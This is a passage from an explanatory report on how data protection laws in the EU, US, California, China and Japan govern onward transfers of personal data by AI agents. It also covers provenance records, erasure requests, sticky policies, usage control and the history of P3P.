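2. The exporter sends the data, or otherwise makes it available, to a different controller or processor (the importer).
3. The importer is in a country outside the area, whether or not the GDPR also applies to it.

Access to the data is enough to meet the second part, even if nobody copies it. A support company abroad that views Ana's record on a screen is therefore receiving a transfer. An employee who opens the clinic's database while travelling abroad makes no transfer, because she is part of the clinic. By the same logic, the clinic could run its scheduling subagent on its own computer in another country without making a transfer, though it would still have to deal with the risks. If it ran the subagent on a rented cloud server there, it would be making a transfer.

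It can be hard to tell from an API's web address which rules apply. Suppose the translation company is a European subsidiary of an American firm and keeps all its data in Europe. Sending it Ana's instructions is not a transfer. If its software then sends them to a language model hosted by another company in the United States, that is a transfer. The clinic shares responsibility for it with the translation company, even though the clinic's assistant contacted only a European service.

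### When Ana sends the data herself

Under the GDPR, a person who discloses her own data is not a controller or processor, so there is no exporter and no transfer. The EDPB gives the example of Maria, in Italy, who books a room on a New York hotel's website. If the hotel does not target or monitor people in Europe, the GDPR does not apply to it. But if Maria books through a European online travel agency, the agency collects her data as a controller and makes a transfer when it sends the data to the hotel.

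The assistant on Ana's phone could fit either example. If she runs open-source software that fills in a foreign company's form for her, she is probably in Maria's position on the hotel website. If a European company runs the assistant and decides which services it can call, that company looks much more like the travel agency.

A footnote in the guidelines supports this distinction by treating a website's operator, not the visitor, as the source of data the site discloses through cookies, even though the visitor's browser sends it. Where the data physically starts is therefore not decisive, and a provider that determines what its assistant sends probably cannot avoid the transfer rules by running the software on Ana's phone. But the guidelines date from February 2023, and none of their examples involves an AI agent.

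European law may protect a booking message when a company's assistant sends it to a hotel, but not when Ana's own software sends the hotel the same message. She is unlikely to know whether her message is protected.

### The standard contractual clauses

An exporter needs a legal route for each transfer. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country's protection of personal data is essentially equivalent to the EU's. Without one, exporters often use standard contractual clauses, a fixed text that both parties sign. Article 49 also allows some transfers without either, for example when they are necessary for a contract with the person. That exception suits the transfer for a single hotel booking better than a clinic's routine transfer of every patient's instructions.

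*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914* (2021) sets out the current clauses in four modules. The right module depends on whether each party is a controller or a processor. The clinic would use Module Two for a foreign translation company, which is its processor, and Module One for a foreign taxi company, which is a separate controller.

The clauses define an onward transfer more broadly than Article 44, which mentions passing data from one foreign country to another. They also cover passing it to another company in the importer's own country. Under Module One, the importer may do this if the next recipient agrees to be bound by the clauses. Otherwise, it needs one of these grounds:

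- an adequacy decision that covers the onward transfer
- another safeguard that the GDPR recognises
- a binding agreement that gives the same protection, with a copy for the exporter
- a need to pursue or defend legal claims
- a need to protect someone's vital interests
- if nothing else applies, the person's explicit consent, after she learns who will receive the data, why, and what the risks are.

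A processor has less freedom under Module Two. The translation company may disclose Ana's instructions only if the clinic has told it to in writing, and it cannot rely on her consent instead. For sub-processors, the clauses follow Article 28 of the GDPR on authorisation, matching duties and liability. The parties set the notice period for any change of sub-processor when they sign.

The contract with the sub-processor must also include rights that Ana can enforce herself. If the translation company goes bankrupt or disappears, the clinic can end the sub-processor's contract and order it to delete or return the data. This gives the clinic some direct control over the sub-processor, which a customer would not normally have over its supplier's supplier.

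The clauses are also stricter about purpose than the GDPR because they have no compatibility test. A Module One importer may use the data only for the purpose stated in an annex, unless it has the person's prior consent or needs the data for legal claims or vital interests. A European taxi company might be able to justify using Ana's trips to plan its fleet, but a foreign one bound by these clauses would need her consent.

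The Commission drafted the clauses with "long and complex processing chains" in mind. An optional docking clause lets a new company join an existing contract by completing the appendix and signing an annex, if the other parties agree. Software could do this paperwork in seconds. But the parties must also have no reason to believe the importer's local laws would prevent it from complying. To judge this, they have to consider the nature of the data, the type of recipient and the authorities' powers to demand access. The clinic could make this assessment in advance for a few countries, but its assistant could not make it credibly during a booking.

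### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework

The clinic may not need the clauses if an American recipient is certified under the Data Privacy Framework, a set of principles that US companies can choose to adopt. The Commission treats data sent to certified companies as adequately protected. Companies that adopt the principles must follow them, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main enforcer.

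Before sending data, the exporter must check a public list to confirm that the U.S. company's certification is active and covers that data, according to the EDPB's *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework F.A.Q. for European businesses* (2026). Companies renew their certification every year. The exporter must also inform people about who will receive their data. If the recipient is a processor, the exporter still needs the usual processor contract with it. An agent could check the list while choosing a service, so this is one of the few legal checks that suit automation. Some organisations, including banks, insurers and non-profits, cannot join the framework.

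The U.S. Department of Commerce's *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework Principles* use "agent" to mean a third party that performs tasks on a company's behalf and under its instructions, much like a processor under the GDPR. A translation company with only human staff can therefore be an agent. The taxi company is not one, even if it uses an AI agent to take bookings, because it acts as a controller.

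The Accountability for Onward Transfer principle has separate rules for the two kinds of recipient. A certified company that passes data to another controller must sign a contract that limits use of the data to specified purposes consistent with what the person agreed to. The recipient must provide the same level of protection. If it no longer can, it must notify the company and either stop processing the data or take other reasonable steps to fix the problem.

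If the recipient is an agent as the framework defines the term, the certified company must take reasonable steps to ensure that the agent follows the principles. The company must also stop any unauthorised processing it learns about and show the Department of Commerce the contract's privacy terms on request. The company remains liable for what the agent does with the data unless it proves that it was not responsible for the event that caused the damage.

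People can normally opt out of having their data disclosed to a third party, but not when the third party is acting as an agent. For health data, the principles require an opt-in. The exception for agents comes before that rule and mentions only the ordinary opt-out, so read literally, the text could require Ana's consent before the translation company uses a subcontractor, unless the exception for processing needed for medical care applies. The EDPB has criticised the framework for being unclear about how its principles apply to processors.

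### The framework in the courts

The framework remains in force, but its future is uncertain. The EU's Court of Justice struck down both of its predecessors, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, over US surveillance and the lack of adequate redress (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). The General Court rejected a challenge to the current framework by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, on 3 September 2025. He appealed the following month (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). The appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026, when Duball reported that more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the framework (*EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, 2026).

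In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held that the president can remove FTC commissioners without cause. The European Commission's adequacy decision had referred explicitly to the limits on their removal. In a letter to the European Commission, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, EDPB chair Anu Talus (2026) asked it to assess whether the ruling affects the framework. An article on Verfassungsblog (2026) argued that the removal power rules out any oversight comparable to the European standard.

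According to Duball, Alex Greenstein of the US Department of Commerce sees no practical impact from the ruling, because the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. He added that complaints go first to the company, then to an independent dispute body or arbitration. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the assessment was continuing, but the ruling mainly concerned the framework's commercial side, not government access to data.

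Her distinction is little reassurance about onward transfers, because the rules on them are on the commercial side. If the FTC became less willing to act, a company's promises about its subcontractors would be among the first protections to weaken. Max Schrems, whose cases ended both earlier frameworks, is preparing another challenge. Klingvall noted that the Supreme Court's ruling does not affect the other transfer tools, so a clinic that relies on the framework would be wise to sign the standard clauses as well.

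### Ana's instructions, two hops abroad

Suppose the translation company is American and sends each text to a separate model host in a country without an adequacy decision. The clinic can use either the clauses or the framework for its transfer to the translation company.

| Step | Standard contractual clauses | Data Privacy Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first hop | The clinic and the translation company sign Module Two and assess US law | The clinic checks the company's certification and signs a processor contract |
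| Permission for the second hop | The clinic approves the model host specifically or through a list | The processor contract sets the same kind of condition |
| What binds the model host | A written contract with essentially the same duties | A written contract with the same duties and at least the framework's level of protection |
| If the host misuses the text | The translation company is fully responsible to the clinic | The translation company is fully liable to the clinic |
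| What Ana can do | Enforce many of the clauses herself | Complain to the company, then use a dispute body or arbitration |

The two routes differ at the first hop but are nearly the same at the second. In both, the translation company's software can choose only among hosts that the clinic has authorised and that have already signed a contract. If the model host then used a subcontractor, that hop would also need authorisation and a contract.

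Replacing Ana's name with a placeholder might not avoid these rules. Under *EDPS v SRB*, the instructions remain personal data for the clinic, so the clinic should treat the handover as a transfer until a court rules otherwise.

### HIPAA's chain of contracts

Now suppose Ana's clinic is in Ohio and all the companies are American. HIPAA covers most US healthcare providers and insurers, as well as their business associates, which are companies that handle health information on their behalf. The clinic must have a contract with the translation company before sending it Ana's instructions. That contract must require the translation company to hold any subcontractor that handles the information to the same restrictions. The translation company, not the clinic, signs a contract with the model host, and the host would need one with any subcontractor of its own.

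Since 2013, HIPAA has also bound subcontractors directly. A company becomes a business associate because of the work it does, whether or not it has signed anything. If the translation company's agent sends Ana's text to an unfamiliar model host without a contract, the translation company has broken the rules, and the host may still have duties under HIPAA. The host might not know this, because a request to translate a paragraph doesn't identify the sender as a business associate.

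HIPAA's chain of obligations ends when the recipient is neither a healthcare organisation nor working for one. HIPAA requires authorisation forms to warn patients that a recipient may disclose the information again and that HIPAA may no longer protect it. If Ana downloads her record to an assistant she chose, HIPAA generally does not restrict what the assistant's provider does with it, though other laws may.

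### Financial data and the sender's limits

US financial privacy rules attach limits to the data without relying on a contract. Section 1016.11 of Regulation P, which implements the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, applies to companies that receive non-public personal information from a financial institution. The limits depend on why the company received the data.

A company that receives the data under an exception, for instance to process a bank's accounts, can use and disclose it only for that work or for a few other permitted reasons, such as answering a subpoena. In the regulation's example, a company that receives a customer list to process accounts may show the list to its auditors but may not use it for marketing.

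If the company received the data outside those exceptions, for example by buying a customer list, it may use the data for its own purposes. But it may pass the data to an unrelated company only if the bank could lawfully have done so directly, so it must respect the bank's privacy notice and every customer's decision to opt out.

This rule comes closer than most laws to making a restriction follow the data, because each recipient is bound by the bank's limits. It also depends on the recipient knowing those limits. If a bank's agent sends an account history to a fraud-checking service, the service needs to know which exception applies. A buyer of customer data needs an up-to-date list of opt-outs. An agent can supply both only if someone has designed the message to include them.

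### A notice attached to the record

US rules on substance-use treatment records go further. Under 42 CFR 2.32, a federally assisted treatment programme that discloses a patient's record with the patient's written consent must send a written notice of the restrictions with it. The notice has a longer version, which explains when the recipient may use or disclose the record again, and a shorter one, which reads "42 CFR part 2 prohibits unauthorized use or disclosure of these records." Regulators introduced a short notice because many electronic record systems had room for only about 80 characters of free text.

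Amendments from 2024 require each disclosure made with a patient's consent to include a copy of the consent or a clear explanation of its scope, in addition to the short notice. The recipient can then see what the patient agreed to, which the notice alone does not show. Organisations had to comply by 16 February 2026.

The same amendments loosened the rules on redisclosure. A healthcare provider that receives the record for treatment, payment or its own operations can generally pass it on as HIPAA allows, though not for use in legal proceedings against the patient. For many other recipients, the restrictions depend on whether they received the notice, so leaving it out could weaken the patient's protection as well as break the rule.

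An agent can meet this requirement with any recipient, even one it has just discovered, because attaching text needs no negotiation. But if the receiving agent then summarises the record for another agent, it may drop the notice as boilerplate, or keep the notice but leave out the explanation of what the patient consented to.

### California and China

California's Consumer Privacy Act requires a business to have a contract with the recipient when it sells personal information to a third party, shares it for advertising based on people's activity across different services, or discloses it to a service provider. The contract must limit the information to specified purposes and require the same level of protection as the act. The business must be able to check how the recipient uses the information and to stop any misuse.

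The state's regulations add that the contract must describe the purposes specifically, not just refer to the agreement as a whole. They also bar a third party without a proper contract from using the information. A service provider that brings in another company must notify the business and bind that company in writing, and the same requirements apply if that company brings in another.

The act is more lenient toward senders than European law. A business with the required contract is generally not liable for a recipient's violation if it had no reason to expect one. Under the act, a disclosure that the consumer directs the business to make is also not a sale. When Ana tells a travel app to book a particular taxi company, the app may therefore need no contract under the act's rules for third parties. It is less clear whether "arrange my trip" counts as a direction to disclose her data to a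 company that the app's agent picks. The act also exempts much of the health information that HIPAA covers.

China's Personal Information Protection Law relies more on permission. Under Article 21, an organisation that entrusts data to another company must agree with it on the purpose, duration and method of the processing, the types of data, and the protective measures, and must supervise the work. The other company may not delegate the work without the organisation's consent, and must return or delete the data when the arrangement ends. These rules would suit the translation company.

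Article 23 applies when the recipient decides for itself how to use the data, as the taxi company does. The sender must tell Ana the recipient's name and contact details, the purpose and method of processing, and the types of data. It must also get her separate consent, meaning consent to this particular disclosure. The recipient must keep to the purpose, method and types of data she was told about, and needs new consent to change the purpose or method.

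Article 23 requires the recipient to be named, so approving "licensed taxi companies" as a category would not be enough. An assistant could instead find a car, show Ana the company's name and the data to be sent, and wait for her to agree. The taxi company would have to ask her again before passing her data to an independent dispatcher. Article 13 waives consent when processing is necessary for a contract with the person. This arguably covers many bookings, but how far it overrides Article 23's requirement for separate consent is debatable.

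### Which rules can an agent meet at run time?

Whether an agent can comply with onward-disclosure rules when it chooses a recipient in the middle of a task depends more on the legal mechanism than on the country.

| Device | Main examples | What it assumes | If the agent chooses at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission first | Sub-processor approval in the standard clauses; Articles 21 and 23 in China | A known recipient and someone available to decide | Works from an approved list, or if the agent stops to ask |
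| Duties passed down by contract | Standard clauses; Data Privacy Framework; HIPAA; California | A recipient that has signed before the data arrives | Works with companies that have already signed; rarely with a new one |
| Recipient bound directly | Regulation P; HIPAA's rules for subcontractors; substance-use records | A recipient that knows which limits apply and that regulators can reach | Works with a new recipient if the message includes the limits |
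| Sender stays liable | Standard clauses; Data Privacy Framework | A victim who can trace the harm, and a sender able to pay | Applies to any recipient, but does not stop the disclosure |

Permission is the easiest of these for an agent to handle well, since pausing to ask is simple to program. But asking causes delay, and someone who has to approve twenty recipients for one hospital stay will probably stop reading the requests, so her consent will mean little. Asking is more useful for a sensitive or unusual disclosure than for every call to a map service.

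Contracts cause the most trouble, because most of these rules specify what the contract must contain, and a website's standard terms may not match. A marketplace could partly solve this by having every member sign the same terms before joining. Agents could then choose freely among members. The docking clause would let new companies join such an agreement for transfers abroad, though someone would still have to vet them.

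Direct duties best fit the way agents work because they need no earlier relationship between the parties. However, the recipient may not know that the data it received is restricted. The notice for substance-use records addresses this with very little effort, and the same approach could work for other kinds of data. But a notice does not create a duty where the law provides none, and a regulator may be unable to enforce a duty against a recipient abroad.

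The sender's liability does not depend on how its AI agent found the recipient, so the sender has a reason to limit the agent's choices beforehand. That reason is stronger under some laws than others. Under the Data Privacy Framework, a company is liable for its subcontractor unless it proves it was not responsible, while California largely excuses a business that signed the right contract. HIPAA falls in between. A clinic can be liable for a business associate that is legally its agent, which depends largely on how much control the clinic has over the work.

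## Tracing data along the chain and calling it back

Ana can enforce her rights only against companies she knows about. European law helps her identify them, but each controller has to account only for its own disclosures. Tracing her data further depends on records that few laws require.

### Finding out who has the data

Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, a privacy notice must list the recipients of personal data or their categories, so the clinic's notice could just say "transport companies". But when an agent brings in recipients that the controller had not planned for, the AEPD expects the controller to tell people who those recipients are. A notice written last year can't name a taxi company that the assistant found this morning, but the clinic could name it in Ana's booking confirmation.

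After a handover, Ana can ask for the recipients' names under Article 15. The main authority is the CJEU's *RW v Österreichische Post AG* (2023). In 2019, RW asked the Austrian postal company to name the recipients of his data. The company replied that it offered data to trading partners for marketing. During the lawsuit, it listed only categories of recipient, such as mail-order advertisers, charities and political parties. Article 15 refers to "recipients or categories of recipient", and two Austrian courts held that the company could choose which to provide.

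The Court of Justice gave that choice to the person making the request. Without names, RW could not check whether the recipients were authorised to have his data, or ask them to correct or erase it. A controller may give categories instead of names only if it cannot identify the recipients, for instance because it doesn't know them yet, or if it shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

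If the clinic's assistant contacted a company last week and nobody kept a record, the clinic might say that it cannot identify the recipient. The Court did not rule on this situation, but accepting that excuse would reward bad record-keeping, and the GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance. Baker McKenzie's *Court of Justice of the European Union confirms individuals have the right* suggests keeping up-to-date records of data sharing.

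The judgment also did not address recipients further down the chain. The clinic should be able to name the translation company's cloud host, because the EDPB expects controllers to have every sub-processor's details at hand. But Ana would have to ask the taxi company for the dispatcher's name. Each controller has a month to reply, or three for complex requests, so if she doesn't know the companies in a chain, learning the second recipient's name could take two to six months. She can also trace the data backward if the dispatcher texts her, because Article 15 entitles her to any available information about where it got her number.

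The clinic's scheduling subagent would not appear in a list of recipients, because it is part of the clinic. But Ana may still be able to find out when it used her record. In *Pankki S* (2023), a bank customer in Finland wanted to know who had looked at his data. The Court of Justice held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the consultations, though not normally to the employees' names. The same reasoning should apply when software consults the data.

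### Japan's paired records

Japan's privacy act requires many companies to record transfers of personal data as they happen. Under Article 29, a company that gives the data to a third party must record who received it and what it contained. Under Article 30, the recipient must check who the sender is and how the sender obtained the data, and keep its own record. Companies usually keep these records for three years, and the people the data is about can ask to see them. The duties followed a 2014 leak in which customer data from the education company Benesse passed through a series of list brokers. Because both companies keep records, an investigator can start with either company and compare its record with the other's.

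Much of what agents do falls outside these duties. A company doesn't have to record that it gave data to a contractor, such as the translation company. The regulator's guidelines also exempt a company that shares data on a person's behalf and at her request, which could cover an assistant that books a taxi for Ana.

The Japanese parliament amended the act on 10 July 2026. According to PwC's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026), the act also applies to foreign companies that handle data about people in Japan in connection with offering them goods or services. A law firm's guide to the changes, *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告* (Watanabe 渡邉, 2026), explains that the record-keeping duty becomes stricter for "opt-out" transfers, which list brokers use to supply data without prior consent. The sender will have to ask for the recipient's identity and intended use, and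 record the answers. A ban on false answers starts on 17 January 2027, with a fine of up to ¥100,000. Most of the other changes must take effect by 16 July 2028.

The amendment also allows sharing without consent when it is clearly not against the person's wishes. Watanabe gives the example of a booking site that sends a guest's details to a hotel. Article 29 currently exempts transfers made under the act's exceptions to consent from record-keeping. If it also covers the new exception, brokers will have to keep fuller records while an agent's ordinary hotel booking may need none.

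Companies in Japan that share data without consent for statistics or AI development will have to publish their own name and the recipient's. Rijo (2026), in *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data*, reports that draft rules from October would require a public web page that search engines can read. The recipient cannot pass the data on under the same exception, so this chain should end after one transfer.

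### A provenance record for two hops

To answer Ana's questions, each company needs a provenance record, which shows where data came from, who handled it and who received it. The records for her pick-up address might look like this:

| Field | First hop | Second hop |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | R1 | R2 |
| Data | Pick-up address, item 204 | Pick-up address, item 204 |
| Original source | Ana, through the clinic | Ana, through the clinic |
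| Sender | Clinic | Taxi company |
| Recipient | Taxi company | Dispatcher |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 9:14:05 | 3 November 2026, 9:14:08 |
| Purpose | Rides to physiotherapy | Assigning drivers to those rides |
| Previous record | R0, the clinic's record of collecting the address | R1 |

Anyone holding R2 can follow the links back to R1 and R0. But an erasure request has to travel the other way, and R1 has no link to R2 because R2 did not exist yet when the clinic created R1. The taxi company must therefore either send the clinic a copy of R2 or be able to look up every later record that refers to R1.

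PROV, a set of standards that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) completed in 2013, provides a common vocabulary for such records. It describes entities, such as the address in a message; activities, such as making a booking; and agents, meaning any person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. Standard relations connect them. For example, "wasDerivedFrom" can link a summary to the message it came from, and "actedOnBehalfOf" can link the taxi company's software to the company. PROV is stable and well documented, but it only describes events and cannot make the taxi company keep records or share them.

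A2A's traceability extension is much less mature. The A2A Project offers it as an example alongside its sample code, not as part of the core protocol. It lets an agent report the steps it took, including calls to tools and other agents. A2A's *Extensions* says that extensions are off by default, so the client has to ask for one, and an agent that doesn't support it may ignore the request. The clinic's assistant could check Agent Cards and choose only taxi companies that offer tracing, but it would still rely on the taxi company's agent to report every call.

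### What an agent was allowed to do and what it sent

A signed delegation chain records what each agent has permission to do. The clinic might issue the taxi company's agent a credential to arrange Ana's rides until the end of November. That agent then issues the dispatcher's agent a narrower credential to assign drivers. Each credential has a digital signature, so the dispatcher's agent can verify that its authority traces back to the clinic.

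With OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, a single access token can already list the successive parties acting for someone. Standards for chains of agents across several companies are at an earlier stage. *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, 2026) lists requirements for a future protocol. No agent should be able to grant more authority than it received, and every agent should be able to verify the chain cryptographically. The document is an individual draft that expires on 23 November 2026.

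Even a perfect delegation chain would not show which data an agent sent. The taxi company's agent could use the same valid credential to send the dispatcher only the pick-up address, or to add Ana's phone number and a remark about her knee. A provenance record could show which data the agent sent, and whether an agent sent data without any permission. The clinic needs both the delegation chain and the provenance records, and can connect them by including the credential's number in each provenance record.

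Reddy and colleagues want protocols to signal when someone has revoked a credential. Revocation would stop the dispatcher's agent from making further requests, but the agent would still have the address it had already received.

A signature on a provenance record shows who made the record and that nobody has changed it since, but a company can sign a record that leaves something out. If the recipient also signs for what it received, as Japan's paired records would suggest, a careless omission becomes easier to spot, though two companies can still hide a handover if both want to.

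### Ana asks for erasure

After her last ride, Ana asks the clinic to delete her booking details. The clinic may have to keep her medical record by law, but it no longer needs the details, so Article 17 probably gives her the right to have them erased. The clinic deletes them from its database and then has to find the other copies.

The AEPD says that controllers must design an agent's memory so that people can exercise their rights over it, and recommends making it searchable and erasable. It also distinguishes switching off stored memory from telling the agent to disregard what it has stored, which leaves the data in place. If an assistant promises to forget Ana's address, the address stays stored unless the software around the assistant deletes it.

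The search is harder if the memory is spread across several services. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* describes an assistant that helps someone find a physical therapist and later uses that request when the person applies for disability accommodations. The information is spread across scheduling, mapping and healthcare tools, and the user has no single place to review or delete it.

**Summaries.** Suppose the scheduling subagent wrote, "Patient lives above the pharmacy by the station; allow ten extra minutes." A search for Ana's street would miss this note, although it reveals where she lives. A "wasDerivedFrom" link would let the clinic find the note if the software created the link when the subagent wrote it. Working out later which notes came from her address would be slow and unreliable.

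A language model that serves many of the clinic's tasks may log the text of all of them. The clinic may have good reason to keep some security logs for a while, so erasing an address from them might have to wait until they expire. Keeping the address out of the logs is easier. The AEPD recommends that shared components log only the origin and type of each request, and that the controller keep any necessary content in a separate log for each kind of processing.

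Article 19 requires the clinic to tell every recipient about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The same duty applies to corrections. If Ana stays with her daughter while recovering, the clinic must pass on the corrected address. A taxi company has good reason to use it, but recipients are more likely to resist erasure than correction.

Data is easier to call back from processors than from controllers, because the clinic can instruct the translation company to delete a text and to pass the instruction on to its cloud host. The taxi company is a controller, so it decides for itself whether Article 17 applies to its copy. It might have to keep invoices for tax purposes, but it would struggle to justify keeping the wheelchair request once the rides are over and paid for.

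If the taxi company refuses to erase the address, the dispatcher may never hear of Ana's request, because Article 19 requires a controller to notify recipients of an erasure only if it has carried out the erasure itself. The clinic could prevent this by requiring the taxi company, in their contract, to forward all such requests. Otherwise, Ana must find the dispatcher and ask it directly.

Shared consent can link the companies in a chain more strongly. In *Proximus* (2022), several telephone directories relied on one subscriber's consent. The Court of Justice held that he could withdraw it by contacting any of them, and that a regulator could require the directory he contacted to inform both the company that supplied his data and the directories it had passed the data to. If the clinic, the taxi company and the dispatcher all relied on a single consent from Ana, she could likewise withdraw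 it by contacting any of them. Taxi bookings usually rest on other legal grounds, so she often won't have this option.

If the dispatcher has already trained a model on its bookings, deleting Ana's address from the training data does not remove what the model learned from it. Retraining the model without her data would, but a company is unlikely to do that for one passenger. Methods for making a model "unlearn" particular examples take less computing than retraining, but it is difficult to prove that they have removed everything. The address may also have left no recoverable trace in the model. The EDPB said in December 2024 that regulators must assess case by case whether a model is anonymous, and that they can order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model. That power may deter companies from unlawful training, but it doesn't give Ana a practical way to retrieve one address.

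### When the trail is itself sensitive

A detailed trail is itself a privacy problem. Anyone who reads the two records for Ana's address learns that she is a clinic's patient and that she needs physiotherapy. The requirements from Reddy and colleagues would make this worse in one respect, because every agent in a chain must be able to identify whoever originally authorised the task. If Ana authorised it, the dispatcher learns her name, which it does not need, and if the clinic did, the dispatcher learns that the passenger is probably a patient.

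One common answer is to store a hash, a short code computed from the data, instead of the data itself. A company can later check whether an address matches the code. But a simple hash protects an address poorly because there are few possible addresses. A laptop can hash all 50,000 addresses in a town in under a second and see which one matches. Mixing in a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret, and destroying the key later makes the code practically useless.

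Hashing the record may not take it outside the law either. Japan's amendment creates a category for information that someone can use to contact a person. Watanabe warns that hashed contact details can still fall into this category if the company has a table that matches them to the originals.

Deleting the record of disclosures early would limit the damage from a leak, but it can defeat Ana's right to know who received her data. In *Rijkeboer* (2009), Rotterdam kept information about recipients for one year and the personal data itself for much longer. The Court of Justice held that this did not strike a fair balance unless keeping the information longer would have been an excessive burden. A clinic that deletes R1 after 30 days but keeps Ana's address for years would face the same objection. The clinic should normally keep the record for at least as long as it keeps the data, plus enough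 time to deal with an erasure request or a claim.

References are more promising. The records above contain "item 204" in place of the address, and only the clinic's database connects that number to Ana's street. After the clinic erases the address, the records can still show which companies to notify. The names of the sender and recipient remain revealing, especially if the sender is a cancer clinic, so each company should keep its own records and disclose them only to someone with a right to see them. Tracing is slower this way than with a shared database, and a company's records may be lost if it goes bankrupt. But a shared database would show anyone who broke into it which patients were receiving what kind of care, and that risk outweighs the benefit of saving Ana a few letters.

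## Attaching usage restrictions to the data

A provenance record can show that the dispatcher has Ana's address, but not what the dispatcher may do with it. To specify that, the clinic has to send a usage restriction with the address. Researchers have worked on such restrictions since about 2002 and have found good ways to write them, but have had much less success getting companies to follow them.

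### Sticky policies

A sticky policy is a machine-readable usage restriction that travels with the data. Günter Karjoth, Matthias Schunter and Michael Waidner introduced the idea in 2002, proposing that a customer's privacy preferences accompany her data so that every holder could apply them. According to *Sticky Policies* (Pearson and Casassa Mont, 2011), the original proposal had no strong method of attaching the policy to the data, so a recipient could delete the policy and keep the data.

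Casassa Mont, Pearson and Bramhall (2003), in *Towards Accountable Management of Identity and Privacy*, proposed using encryption to solve this. The recipient gets the data in a form it can't read, and a third party, the trust authority, releases the key only if the recipient accepts the terms. In the version that Pearson and Casassa Mont describe, the clinic would send Ana's address to the taxi company as follows:

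1. The clinic writes the policy and encrypts the address with a new key, *K*.
2. It combines *K* with a hash of the policy, encrypts both so that only the trust authority can read them, and signs the result. The taxi company receives this together with the policy and the encrypted address.
3. The taxi company forwards everything except the address to the trust authority.
4. The authority checks the policy against the hash. It may also ask the company for a signed promise, consult a blacklist or test the company's systems.
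5. If the company passes, the authority logs its promise and sends it *K*, and the company decrypts the address.

If the taxi company substituted a more permissive policy, the hash would no longer match. The 2003 design used identifier-based encryption, in which any text can serve as a public key. The policy serves as the encryption key, so a recipient that presents an altered policy gets a decryption key that doesn't work.

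The clinic can also encrypt each field separately. The taxi company could then forward the whole package to the dispatcher, and the authority would give the dispatcher the key to the address but not the key to Ana's phone number. A sender further down the chain can add restrictions to the ones it received, which applies the narrowing rule through encryption.

Pearson and Casassa Mont acknowledge the main weakness, that decryption breaks the link between policy and data. The dispatcher has to decrypt the address to send a driver there, which leaves the address unprotected. The dispatcher can then break its promise, although the authority's log would help an investigator prove that it made one. Another drawback is that the authority learns which companies are asking for data about the clinic's patients.

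Companies showed little interest in attaching policies to data. In a 2007 blog post, *Identity = Data + Policies*, Casassa Mont wrote that little had changed in commercial identity management since he first argued for the idea.

### Controlling use after access

Ordinary access control makes one decision, when someone asks to open a file. Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), extended the decision to cover the whole period of use. Their model has three kinds of test:

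- authorisations (*A*), which depend on the attributes of the user and the data
- obligations (*B*), which are things someone must do
- conditions (*C*), which concern the surroundings, such as the time of day.

Software can run these tests before the use starts and again while it continues. In simplified form, use is permitted at time *t* only if

*A*(*t*) ∧ *B*(*t*) ∧ *C*(*t*),

where ∧ means "and". The dispatcher might be allowed to see Ana's address only if it has a current booking for her (*A*), records each time it looks at the address (*B*), and does so during operating hours (*C*). If Ana cancels while the address is on a dispatcher's screen, *A* becomes false and the software should close the record.

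Using the data can also change what the recipient may do next. The clinic could allow twelve uses of the address, one for each booking over six weeks, and have the software subtract one after each use.

However, somebody has to run these tests, and Park and Sandhu say that controlling data after it has left the sender requires trusted software on the recipient's side. They leave the design of that software open. They also set aside delegation and the question of how to reconcile the wishes of the person the data is about, its provider and its user. The clinic can therefore use the model to express precise limits on the dispatcher, but not to enforce them.

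### What became of P3P

The web has already tried machine-readable privacy statements on a large scale. The W3C published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 2002, after five years of work. Under P3P, a website described its data practices in a standard file, and the visitor's browser compared the file with the visitor's own preferences. Unlike a sticky policy, the file described the website's practices and did not travel with the visitor's data.

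Most sites that adopted P3P did so because of Internet Explorer 6. By default, the browser blocked third-party cookies that came without a compact policy, a summary made up of three- and four-letter codes. Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 34% of them. Some of the errors were typing mistakes. Of the invalid policies, 98% still got their cookies past the browser's default filter. Only 21% of the sites also had the full policy that the standard required.

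Cranor (2012), in *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, explains that the browser looked only for unacceptable combinations of codes and never checked whether a policy was valid, so it accepted nonsense. Amazon's compact policy at one point consisted of the invented code "AMZN", and Facebook's of "HONK". Thousands of sites had identical faulty policies, which the researchers traced to a Microsoft support page and several blog posts that recommended using them to get around the blocking.

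Cranor considers the lack of incentives the largest barrier to adoption. By 2002, government pressure had eased and the industry had largely lost interest. Ten years later, no regulator had taken public enforcement action over a false P3P policy. The W3C's lawyer, Rigo Wenning, blamed browser makers instead, according to Out-Law News (2009). Firefox, Safari and Chrome never supported P3P. Both explanations are plausible, because a website had little reason to write an accurate policy if few browsers read it and nobody punished false ones.

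*The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006), the last version of P3P, states that P3P has no technical means of making sites follow their policies. The W3C retired the specification in August 2018.

Privacy ratings can influence where people shop. Cranor describes an experiment in which 89 people shopped online with their own credit cards. When search results included a privacy rating based on P3P, a significant number paid more to buy from sites with better policies. However, the policies behind the ratings were often unreliable.

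### Three current vocabularies

Anyone who wants to write a usage restriction today can choose among several standards, which do different jobs.

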